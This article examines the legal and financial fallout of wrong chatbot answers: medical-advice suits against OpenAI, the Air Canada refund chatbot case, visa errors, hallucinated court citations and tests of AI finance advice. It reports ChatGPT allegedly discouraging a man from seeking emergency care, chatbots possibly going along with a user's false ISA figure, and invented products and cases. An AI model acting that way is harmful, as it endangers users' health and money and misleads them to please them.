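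Winters also brings ordinary negligence claims, which concern the company's conduct rather than the product. He must show that OpenAI owed him reasonable care, failed to provide it and injured him as a result. His lawyers allege that Altman cut months of safety testing to days so that GPT-4o would launch before a competitor's model. In his remaining claims, Winters accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users, unfair business practices and invasion of privacy, and accuses Altman personally of mishandling safety work after taking it over.

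The lawyers seem to have adapted parts of the complaint from other suits. In one passage they argue that consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which have nothing to do with Winters's story. They also ask for "survival damages", which normally go to the estate of someone who has died. Two of the organisations behind his suit also represent the family in an overdose case from May 2026 and had earlier sued chatbot makers over delusions and self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Reusing passages would not make his account of the messages less true, but a complaint is a piece of advocacy.

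### "ChatGPT is not a doctor"

OpenAI responded to the Winters suit much as it had to the bromide case. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it in place of medical care (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). Winters argues that ChatGPT went beyond giving information and began to practise medicine, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

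Product law covers uses that a maker could reasonably foresee, as well as the purpose it states. OpenAI almost certainly foresaw health questions, since it reported in January 2026 that 40 million people a day ask them. Hansen cites a Mesothelioma Center survey in which more than half of Americans had used AI to check symptoms, and one in three of those said they would skip or delay care if it told them that care was unnecessary. People may not do what they say in a survey, but this finding makes it harder to call Winters's behaviour unforeseeable.

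ChatGPT Health launched about six months after Winters's embolism, so it cannot have encouraged him. According to the complaint, OpenAI was already claiming in August 2024 that models like GPT-4o could "widen access to health-related information", which is more useful to his case. The complaint also says that OpenAI did not bar users from seeking personalised medical advice without a licensed professional until October 2025. If so, that rule came too late to help OpenAI's defence.

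The disclaimer is a stronger defense against the claim that OpenAI failed to warn users. ChatGPT carried a label reading "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Winters's lawyers call the label meagre, with some reason, since it gives the same warning for an error about a lung clot as for a misspelled name. But they must show that a better warning would have changed what he did, and he had apparently ignored stronger warnings from people he knew.

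A company whose customer service chatbot gets the company's refund policy wrong cannot easily argue that customers should have asked someone else. ChatGPT is a general tool that people use for recipes, homework and questions about chest pain. OpenAI can fairly say that it does not control what people ask, but it does control how ChatGPT responds, including whether it asks follow-up questions or tells someone to call an ambulance.

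OpenAI might also argue that the US constitution protects ChatGPT's answers as speech. The chatbot company Character.AI tried that defence in an earlier case over a teenager's death. The judge rejected it and let most of the family's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death, and because it came from a federal court in Florida, it does not bind a state judge in San Francisco. Neither the Winters nor the Rosenthal suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

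Pusateri also warned that blaming chatbots for medical outcomes could make it harder for people to use helpful tools. Some of what Winters is asking for carries that risk. He wants a court to make ChatGPT refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment, which would block good answers along with bad ones. He also wants it to end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help, which could do harm unless it first told the person to call an ambulance.

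### Proving that the answers caused the harm

In California, Winters must show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in his injury, which means it contributed more than trivially. He must persuade a jury that he would probably have avoided the injury without ChatGPT. Pusateri objected to treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind medical outcomes. The objection is fair as a description of how people make decisions, but it does not answer the legal claim, because OpenAI's conduct need not be the only cause.

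Winters's lawyers offer two accounts of how ChatGPT hurt him, which need different evidence. In the first, its advice kept him in the recliner, and sitting still caused the clots. In the second, he already had small clots when the dizziness began, and ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis stopped anyone from finding them. Winters favours the second in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, where he says that he had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks. If clots caused the first dizzy spell, the recliner did not cause those clots, but weeks of sitting could have added new ones, so both accounts could be partly true.

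A weakness of the first account is that Winters might have stayed in the recliner whatever ChatGPT told him, since he was there largely because he felt faint when he moved. He would need to show that he could have moved more, or that a doctor would have protected him in another way, such as with anti-clotting drugs.

The second looks stronger, though it depends on what would have happened at a hospital in June. OpenAI can argue that a doctor might also have missed the clots, since the medics who examined him on June 8 did not find an emergency. But the medics saw him once, after a single collapse. A doctor who heard two weeks later that he still felt faint whenever he stood would have had much better reason to order a scan.

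Winters's wife and church wanted him to get medical help. He therefore had an easy way to get it, which makes it more plausible that he would have gone without ChatGPT's reassurance. OpenAI can reply that he was probably going to stay at home anyway, since he disregarded his wife of 29 years, who is a nurse. The full chat log would help decide between these explanations. His case is strong if he kept proposing to go to hospital and ChatGPT kept talking him out of it, but much weaker if he began each conversation determined not to go.

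OpenAI can win by leaving the jury unconvinced that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the embolism, without proving that something else caused it. Even if Winters wins, the jury can reduce his damages for his own share of the fault.

The medical side of the epilepsy suit may be easier to prove, because stopping anti-seizure medicine is a well-known cause of dangerous seizures. If ChatGPT did design the schedule and tell her to continue despite seizures, the main dispute would be whether she would have stopped the drug without ChatGPT's advice.

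## Wrong answers about refunds, visas and court cases

The suits over medical advice are still waiting for a ruling, but in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a grieving customer for a much smaller loss. The airline's website chatbot had told the customer that passengers could claim a discount after flying. Other people got wrong answers about visas from ChatGPT or Google, or filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented, and most of them seem to have borne the losses themselves. Each error came to light because someone else, such as an airline clerk or a judge, had to check the claim.

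### A discount for a funeral trip

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot said that someone who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), reproduces the screenshot Moffatt saved of this reply.

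But the reply also linked to a page on the same website where Air Canada said it did not accept requests after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare was about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming it later. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38.

Moffatt applied for the discount on November 17, the day before flying home. Moffatt was still emailing Air Canada about it in February and sent the airline the screenshot that month. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund but offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

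The 90-day rule for completed trips did not exist. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether a language model made up the rule or a person wrote it by mistake. Many company chatbots of the time chose from replies that staff had written in advance, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of that month.

### Why Air Canada lost

The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal hears small claims, usually without lawyers. Air Canada argued there that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

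Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that doing so cost them money. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was buying a service from it.

Air Canada's best argument was that the chatbot had linked to the correct rule, so Moffatt could have read it. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice for the full price, because Moffatt had looked into the discount before booking and pursued it carefully afterwards.

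Rivers set the damages at the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the trip would have cost at the bereavement fare. This is a fair measure, because a customer who knew the real rule could presumably have asked for the discount before flying. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02. The damages should probably have been C$20 higher, because Rivers put the cost of the two tickets at C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36 and added up one of the reduced fares C$10 too high.

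Lawyers disagree about how much the decision matters. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it a milestone but also an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially, but expects many similar disputes. A small-claims decision does not bind the courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly, relying on the contract terms for its flights without giving the tribunal a copy. A company that showed the tribunal a clear term about its chatbot might do better.

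### Turned away at the airport

Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, missed a conference in Chile in March 2025 after ChatGPT told him he did not need a visa. The OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, lists harm to his finances and reputation but gives no figure for his loss and mentions no refund. As a speaker, he may have been hurt more by missing the conference than by the cost of the ticket. The entry's AI-written summary places him at a Chilean airport, which may be wrong because airlines normally check visas before departure.

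ChatGPT hallucinated an answer about a real rule. Visa rules are difficult for language models because they vary with the traveller's nationality and keep changing. In September 2025, six months after Pollard's trip, Chile introduced new entry requirements for citizens of 104 countries and exempted Australia, according to KPMG's *Chile* (2025). Even a model that had learned the old rules correctly could mislead travellers after such a change.

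Mery Caldass, a Spanish influencer, asked ChatGPT whether she needed a visa for Puerto Rico, and it correctly answered no. Puerto Rico is a US territory, and Spaniards can make short visits without a visa, but they must get an ESTA, an online travel authorisation, before they travel. In August 2025 airline staff refused to let her and her partner board without one, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport*. Ata, in *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral*, calls the advice incomplete, and the omission was harmful. Like the Swiss patient who asked whether visual disturbance was possible, Caldass got an accurate answer to a question that was too narrow. A travel agent would have understood that she wanted to know which documents she needed.

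Caldass cried in an airport video that drew more than 6 million views, but she probably lost little, perhaps a day's delay and the cost of changing flights. View from the Wing's *Travel Influencer Asked ChatGPT If She Needed A Visa* reports that she was posting from a concert in Puerto Rico the next day.

In *I Trusted AI for Visa Advice and Was Denied Boarding*, the British travel writer Daniel Ross describes typing a question into Google a few hours before he was due to fly from Colombia to Honduras. Google's Gemini AI answered that UK citizens did not need a visa. At the check-in desk he showed the airline's agent a screenshot of this answer, then opened the British government's website and found that he did need a visa, which only a Honduran embassy could issue. He flew as far as Panama instead.

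Ross paid $100 to change his ticket, $237 for a flight onward to El Salvador and $247 for a hotel night in Panama, and used loyalty points for a second night. His hotel in Honduras refunded $326, although his booking was nonrefundable. Overall, he was about $258 worse off than if the trip had gone to plan. His own figure of $457 includes a $200 flight out of Honduras that he could not use but would have paid for anyway. He writes that credit card travel insurance does not cover visa problems because visas are the traveller's responsibility.

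Even $258 overstates the harm from the wrong answer. If Google had given Ross the correct answer that morning, he would still have had no time to visit an embassy and would have had to change the same bookings. Caldass would have gained much more from a complete answer, because she could have applied for her ESTA online before leaving home.

### Invented cases in court papers

Chatbots sometimes invent the earlier decisions that people cite in court to support their side. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) traces the problem to 2023, when a New York judge penalised two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Among people caught citing invented cases, those without lawyers now outnumber lawyers.

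Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It grew from 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). In October 2026, the legal data company Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885, or 59 percent, involved people representing themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) had put the share at about 60 percent in June.

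The problem may be easing. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, but some of it may reflect the time he needs to find decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held in late December. If he is still finding older decisions, the counts for recent quarters will grow too.

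The database cannot show how often chatbots mislead people who go to court without a lawyer, because nobody knows how many filings contain undetected invented cases. Charlotin doubts that the problem is large. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert.

Most people without lawyers lose little money when a court catches chatbot errors in their filings. Charlotin's entries for May 20 to 28, 2026 include 29 decisions about such people.

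| Outcome in Charlotin's database | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Warning or admonishment | 14 |
| No outcome listed | 8 |
| Order to pay money | 3 |
| Document struck out, wholly or partly | 2 |
| Citation treated as unverified | 1 |
| Ban on filing without a lawyer | 1 |

The three payments were US$100, C$100 and US$1,000. By Vaquill's count, the median payment for US lawyers is US$3,000 among cases where the database gives a figure. New York's state judges have also avoided big fines for non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). But judges can choose whether to be lenient. In March 2026 a California appeals court ruled that the state's ban on AI-invented citations applies equally to people without lawyers, according to California Attorney's Fees' *First District Court Of Appeal Publishes Opinion Informing In Pro Per Litigants*.

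Courts tend to become stricter when someone ignores a warning. Paul Kimmel was defending himself in a federal court in Michigan against a company called Lothamer Tax Resolution. In August 2025 the court found citations with errors typical of AI in one of his filings. It told him to verify his citations in future but did not fine him. The court took up his filings again in November, and on December 1 Chief Judge Hala Jarbou imposed $2,900 in sanctions for a pattern of misleading filings, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025).

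A Quebec man representing himself in a dispute with his ex-wife over the division of their assets cited four decisions that ChatGPT had invented, two of them supposedly from the Supreme Court of Canada. A lawyer he consulted told him before he filed his arguments that the cases did not exist, but he left them in. On August 11, 2026, the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered him to pay his ex-wife C$1,000, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026). Most of the responsibility is his, because he knew the cases were false when he filed them.

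Losing a claim can be far worse than paying a fine. On May 21, 2026, Canada's Federal Court struck out the written argument of Maryia Sinkova, who was representing herself against the immigration minister and had cited six invented cases. For *Mojtabavi v. Blinken*, a California case from December 2024, Charlotin lists "multiple fake cases" and a dismissal with prejudice, which means the person cannot bring the same claim again. It is unclear from his entry whether the court dismissed the claim because of the fake cases or because it was weak anyway.

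The tribunal that ruled for Moffatt has also dealt with invented cases. According to Sookman (2026), its rules now forbid people to cite nonexistent cases or laws or to submit fabricated evidence, including material made by AI. In two decisions from May 2026, it gave no weight to arguments based on invented cases. Charlotin lists a warning in one and no penalty in the other.

Chatbot errors in court filings also waste the time of judges and opposing lawyers, who must look for cases that do not exist, as several courts complain in Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. A warning to the person who filed the error does not compensate them. The article also describes advocates who hope AI will help people who cannot afford a lawyer to use the courts. A harsh policy on mistakes could deter some of those people from trying.

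### How gatekeepers limit the loss

A gatekeeper is someone who must check a claim before granting what a person wants. The check happens at a predictable point, so an error rarely goes unnoticed for long. A traveller learns at the check-in desk that she lacks a document, and someone who cites an invented case risks being caught as soon as a judge or opposing lawyer looks it up. By contrast, nobody had to approve what the Seattle man put on his food, and someone who follows bad advice about savings or tax may not find out for years.

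The check also limits how much the person can lose. Moffatt could lose the difference between two fares, and Ross the cost of rearranging a few days of travel. Most people stop relying on the answer once the gatekeeper refuses, so the damage does not build up as it did in the bromide case. People can lose more when something valuable depends on the gatekeeper's decision, such as a speaking engagement or an immigration case.

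The harm also depends on when the error is found. Moffatt discovered the real rule after buying both tickets, and the travellers discovered theirs after booking flights and hotels, but the Quebec man's lawyer caught the invented cases before they could harm him. Other people can often check early too, because the relevant rules are usually public. Smartraveller, the Australian government's travel advice service, specifically advises double-checking what AI tools say about visas and local laws. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, has a free tool that shows whether a cited US case exists.

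But gatekeepers catch only some kinds of error. Hicks warns that AI can cite a real case for a point that the case does not support. She adds that in tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments or conceded points unnecessarily. A judge may reject a weak argument without suspecting that a chatbot wrote it. The person who filed it may lose the case without learning why, and Charlotin would not know to record it.

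Gatekeepers are also much better at exposing answers that promise too much than answers that promise too little. If Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Moffatt that the airline offered no bereavement discount, Moffatt would have paid the full fare or stayed home, and no employee would have had a claim to refuse. A traveller who wrongly believes that she needs an expensive visa may cancel her trip before reaching a check-in desk. Such errors could be common, but they are unlikely to make the news or reach a tribunal.

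### Who pays for the error

Moffatt and Ross both saved a screenshot of a wrong answer, but only Moffatt's helped recover any money. Moffatt showed it to the company that had given the answer and was keeping the extra fare. Ross showed his to an airline that had told him nothing about visas and was right to refuse him, because it could not have accepted Google's mistake in place of a visa. Similarly, a judge cannot treat a case invented by a chatbot as law, and the person who files the papers is responsible for what is in them.

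When a company's chatbot misstates the company's policy, several parts of a negligent misrepresentation claim become easier to prove. The sale creates a duty of care. The company knows its policy better than anyone, so the mistake is hard to excuse, and the customer has good reason to trust its website. The loss is often the difference between two prices. The company can also correct the mistake by honouring the promise, but OpenAI can't do that when its chatbot gives a wrong answer about Chilean visas, because it doesn't issue them.

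Suing the maker of a general chatbot is harder. OpenAI did not sell Pollard his flight or decide who could enter Chile. It can argue that it owed him no duty to get visa rules right. It can also argue that relying on ChatGPT was unreasonable, because OpenAI warns users to check important information and official sources are easy to find. The user must also prove what the chatbot answered and what a correct answer would have changed. Ross has the screenshot, but he would struggle to prove that a correct answer would have changed anything, because he asked so late.

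Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who argues that AI agents act for whoever deploys them. A company would be liable for the mistakes of people it hired to write its summaries, Schneier reasons, so it should also be liable for an AI's. That argument would help Ross, since Google wrote the answer with its own AI and displayed it on its own service. But companies are not always liable for their human writers' mistakes. A reader who misses a flight because of an error in a printed guidebook cannot count on compensation from the publisher, since a court may find that the publisher owed no duty to someone it never dealt with.

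The size of the loss also affects whether people sue. The suits over medical advice involve injuries serious enough to justify a long legal fight, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $258 from Google. Moffatt could pursue a similar sum because the tribunal charged C$125, decided the case from written evidence and did not require a lawyer.

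## Wrong answers about savings, tax and investments

In September 2025 the UK consumer group Which? asked several chatbots, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA, or Individual Savings Account, shelters interest and investment gains from tax, but savers can pay in at most £20,000 a year. Which? had used the wrong figure on purpose. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and that Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice on investing all £25,000.

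The user supplied the wrong figure of £25,000, so neither tool made it up. Both made a harmful omission by not mentioning the £20,000 ISA limit, which a financial adviser would have raised first. Sycophancy may also have played a part. Which? could have tested this by asking ChatGPT for the ISA limit in a fresh conversation. A correct answer would mean that ChatGPT had probably gone along with the user's figure, while a wrong one would mean that it lacked the fact.

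### What the extra £5,000 would cost

A saver who tries to pay all £25,000 to one bank should discover the mistake at once, because HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, requires each provider's systems to block payments above £20,000. But providers do not have to check what a customer has paid in elsewhere, according to HMRC's *How to manage ISA subscriptions*.

Suppose she pays £15,000 into a cash ISA at one bank in April and £10,000 into another bank's cash ISA in July. Both banks accept the money and both accounts look normal. HMRC's *Worked ISA Repair Void Examples* include a similar case, in which a Mrs Gray pays £28,000 into two ISAs and neither provider knows that she has broken the limit.

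If the saver notices before the tax year ends on April 5, she can ask a provider to take out the excess and whatever it has earned. After that date, HMRC (2023) mostly tells savers in her position, on its forum, to do nothing until it writes to them. HMRC's *Submitting returns of information for ISA managers* gives providers until June 4 to report the year's payments. In several of the worked examples, HMRC sends its notice about payments from the 2019–20 tax year in January 2021. On that timetable, she would hear about her July payment 18 months after she made it, but the examples are illustrations and real letters may come earlier or later.

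The second bank would then remove £5,000 and its interest from the ISA. She would keep the money but lose the tax exemption on it. At 4 percent, £5,000 earns about £300 in 18 months. Many people would owe nothing on that, because most UK taxpayers can earn some interest tax-free outside an ISA. Someone who pays tax at 40 percent and has used up that allowance would owe £120. One passage in HMRC's *How to close, void or repair an ISA* seems to remove the exemption from the whole July payment until the correction, which would double the bill to £240. If she had bought shares instead, she might owe tax on any gain.

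So this error would cost most savers little money, but it could worry them. One person on the HMRC forum had called three times and written once without learning what to do. The delay is more serious than the bill, because a saver who follows the same answer every year would break the limit again before the first letter arrived. That wait could shorten if providers have to report monthly, which HMRC planned to require from April 2027, according to ABCUL's briefing for credit unions, *Preparation for Digital ISA reporting* (2025).

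### What Which? found in 2025 and 2026

The ISA question was one of 40 that Which? put to six AI tools in 2025. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Experts, including staff from the group's money and legal helplines, marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes clearly warning users to see a professional when needed. Which? combined the marks into a score out of 100 for each tool.

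In 2026 Which? tested the free versions of five tools on 15 personal finance questions it chose from search trends. Its researchers marked each answer out of 20 on each of five qualities: accuracy, honesty, relevance and usefulness, clarity and context, and ethical responsibility.

| Tool | 2025 score, all subjects | 2026 score, money only | 2026 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
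| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested |

These are average marks, not the share of answers that were right. ChatGPT's 58 percent for accuracy means it averaged 11.6 marks out of 20, which could come from many slightly flawed answers or a few terrible ones.

All five tools scored lower in 2026, but the questions and the marking had both changed, so the scores cannot show whether the tools got worse. Some of the changes in ranking probably came from the choice of subjects. In 2025 Gemini did better on money than Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but worse on law and health. Perplexity fell from first to joint last, partly because it got only 47 percent for ethical responsibility, the lowest mark any tool received on any measure.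 Which? did not report asking the £25,000 question again.

When Which? asked for the best savings rates in 2026, ChatGPT made up a savings product. This error is fairly easy to catch, since a saver who tries to open the account will not find it. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. Several tools gave investment tips without mentioning the risks or the usual advice to hold shares for at least five years.

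A wrong answer about travel insurance could be much more expensive. The consumer group Which? asked about cover for people with existing medical conditions, without mentioning the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back over the past 60 to 180 days, which is an American practice. UK insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A British traveller who doesn't declare last year's heart trouble might discover the mistake only when her insurer refuses to pay for hospital treatment abroad.

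The tools did best on questions with stable, widely published answers, such as how equity release works (borrowing against a home or selling part of it) and how much the state pension is worth.

Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. That is a good reason to ignore small gaps between tools, but an outdated tax rate is wrong regardless of the sample size. OpenAI replied that its own tests with web search switched on gave different results. Which? also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells money guidance for £49 a year and presented the 2026 test as a contest between chatbots and its own journalists. That interest could bias its marks for clarity or ethical responsibility more easily than its findings of factual errors.

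### Advice followed for a lifetime

Which? mostly tested facts and rules. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined general advice on spending, saving and investing, and what would happen to people who followed it all their adult lives. Its results are much more favourable to chatbots.

The team, from MIT and Stanford, recruited 1,000 US adults online and asked each to write three messages to a chatbot, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. Screening left 952 usable sets of messages. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each year of a simulated life, the program picked messages by a real person of similar age, income and job status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's own, and sent the result to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the reply into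 dollar amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then applied random pay changes, job losses and market returns before moving on to the next year.

The researchers compared these lives with what the survey respondents did and with an economic model of good lifetime decisions. In that model, people save while working, spend the savings in retirement, keep a reserve for bad times, and hold fewer shares as they age.

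A third of the respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. Almost all the simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice owned shares, mainly through diversified funds, and almost all had more than $10,000 by the age of 30. The advice also reduced the proportion they held in shares from about age 45. GPT-5.2 covered things people had forgotten to ask about. Only 6 percent of respondents mentioned having cash within reach, but 84 percent of the answers did, usually by recommending an emergency fund. Choukhmane was "somewhat surprised by how good the advice was", according to Vereckey's article *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, from MIT's business school.

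The advice was poor for simulated people who lost their jobs. Their income fell by about half, and under the advice they cut their spending by about as much. In the economic model, spending barely falls, because people live partly on their savings until they find work. Some caution is reasonable when nobody knows how long unemployment will last, and real people also cut back. But the simulated people had built up savings for years under the advice and then hardly used them. The pattern was nearly identical when the researchers added each person's full finances to the message, so missing information does not explain it.

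GPT-5.2 also did little to rebalance portfolios, which means buying and selling to restore the mix of investments a person chose. Suppose an investor with $100,000 wants 60 percent in shares. If shares rise by 30 percent and nothing else changes, they make up 66 percent of her portfolio, and she would need to sell about $7,200 worth to get back to 60 percent. The model mostly advised on where to put new savings and left existing investments alone. When market movements alone would have shifted a portfolio's mix by one percentage point, the simulated person's actual mix shifted by almost one point. Choukhmane and colleagues cite earlier research that found a shift of about half a point in real households. An investor who lets her portfolio drift can end up taking much more risk than she meant to, and may not realise it until shares fall.

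The advice may also lead people to save too much. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the value a person puts on spending next year relative to spending now, which is normally a little below 1. GPT-5.2's advice best fitted a factor of 1.034, as if people valued the enjoyment of spending a dollar next year 3.4 percent more than the same enjoyment today. Over 98 percent of the withdrawals it recommended in retirement were at or below 4 percent of a person's savings, in line with a popular rule of thumb. Someone who follows such advice exactly could live more frugally than necessary and die with a large balance. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that a high target might still make sense if people usually save less than an adviser tells them to.

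They then replaced the respondents' messages with their own detailed prompt, which gave all the figures and asked for professional advice based on lifetime planning. The cuts after a job loss became smaller and shorter, and the discount factor fell to 0.99, but the portfolios drifted as before. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra had much the same strengths and weaknesses as GPT-5.2 when they answered the respondents' messages.

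The study measures what would happen if people followed the advice, which is different from what happens when they only read it. It also leaves out housing, insurance and managing debt. It hardly tests small factual errors, because an answer with the wrong contribution limit can still lead to a sensible amount to save.

That helps explain why Which? was much less impressed. Advice to keep an emergency fund and buy a cheap index fund recurs constantly in training text, as the names of capital cities do, but tax rates, annual limits and the best savings accounts keep changing. A chatbot can look these up online, but it may rely on an old page or an American one.

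### A survey that puts losses at one in five

The best-known figure for actual losses comes from a survey of 2,000 Americans that the polling firm Censuswide conducted for Pearl.com, a company that sells AI answers checked by human experts. According to FA Magazine (2025), 19 percent of respondents said they had lost more than $100 because of bad AI advice, including 27 percent of Generation Z respondents. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) still used the figure in July.

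The finding that 19 percent of Americans lost money on financial advice from AI is hard to believe as it stands. *Poll* (Ohio Society of CPAs, 2025) reports that only 20 percent of people in the same survey had acted on such advice. If both figures describe all 2,000 people, then about 95 percent of those who acted on the advice lost money. The headline of *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost* (Kessel, 2025) gives the 19 percent as a share of people who took AI advice, which would be about 4 percent of adults. But the summary under that headline gives it as a share of all Americans, as do most other reports. The survey's other figures are also inconsistent, since 21 percent said they were buying cryptocurrencies on AI suggestions, slightly more than had supposedly acted on any financial advice from AI.

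The 19 percent also looks high against a 2026 Gallup study, Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*. It found that three-quarters of Americans had sought financial guidance in the past year and one in five of those had used AI, so only about 15 percent of adults had asked AI for financial guidance. Pearl may have counted losses from earlier years, but AI use was less common then.

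Pearl benefits from the finding, because people who fear unchecked AI advice are its likely customers. The figure could still be accurate, but respondents decided what counted as bad advice and were not asked how they had lost the money. Someone who bought a diversified share fund on a chatbot's sound advice, a month before the market fell, could truthfully report a loss of over $100. The poll would also miss anyone who paid high fees for ten years without noticing. Self-reports can show that people blame a chatbot for a loss, which matters for trust, but not that the advice was wrong or that they would have done better without it.

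In a June 2026 Harris Poll of 2,003 US adults for NerdWallet, a personal finance website, 26 percent had asked a chatbot about their own finances, and 27 percent of those had acted on the answer. Of the people who acted, 29 percent said the most recent advice had hurt their finances, 39 percent said it had helped and 32 percent saw no effect, according to El Issa and Renter, in *Data*. People who reported harm therefore make up about 2 percent of adults, an estimate based on roughly 40 respondents. NerdWallet also has a commercial interest, since financial companies pay it to feature their products.

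The same person can also have both good and bad outcomes. Fortune (2025) reported a survey for the finance company Intuit Credit Karma in which 80 percent of the millennials and Generation Z members who had used AI for financial advice said it had helped, while over half said they had made a bad decision.

No independent survey seems to have measured how much money people lose by following wrong chatbot answers. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, found that 16 percent of consumers use AI to support their personal finances, mainly to explain and compare things rather than to make decisions for them. This may keep losses down, but it makes them harder to trace, because people can't easily say how much the chatbot influenced their choice.

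Documented individual losses are scarce too. In April 2024 a saver wrote on the HMRC forum that a "chat bot", apparently his investment company's, had wrongly told him that money in a holding account would not count towards his ISA limit. He took the money out immediately, but his account still showed the allowance as used. Nobody has verified his story, he mentions no financial loss, and the chatbot may have used scripted replies.

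### Why the losses stay hidden

The shortage of cases is weak evidence that such losses are rare, because someone can hold a poor investment for decades without anyone questioning it. A wrong answer about visas is discovered sooner, when an airline clerk checks the passenger's documents on the day of travel.

Investment returns vary so much that a bad choice does not reliably lead to a bad result. Suppose a chatbot recommends a fund that charges one percentage point a year more than an equally good one. At 6 percent a year, $10,000 grows to about $57,400 after 30 years, but at 5 percent it grows to only $43,200, a quarter less. Yearly returns on shares commonly land 15 to 20 points above or below their average. Even over 30 years, luck can easily add or subtract 3 points from an investor's average annual return, which makes the loss of one point hard to notice. The investor could detect the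 loss by comparing her fund with a cheaper one that holds similar shares, but she has no particular reason to look while her balance is growing.

Tax errors come to light more reliably, though often late. In October 2024, the basic rate of UK capital gains tax on shares rose from 10 to 18 percent. Suppose someone sells shares in May 2026 at a taxable gain of £10,000 and uses the old rate, which Copilot and AI Overviews gave. She sets aside £1,000 but will owe £1,800. Her tax return will correct the figure, but she has until the end of January 2028 to file it, and by then she may have spent the other £800. An error that makes her pay too much can last longer. If a chatbot fails to mention a tax relief, the tax office may have no way of knowing that she could have claimed it.

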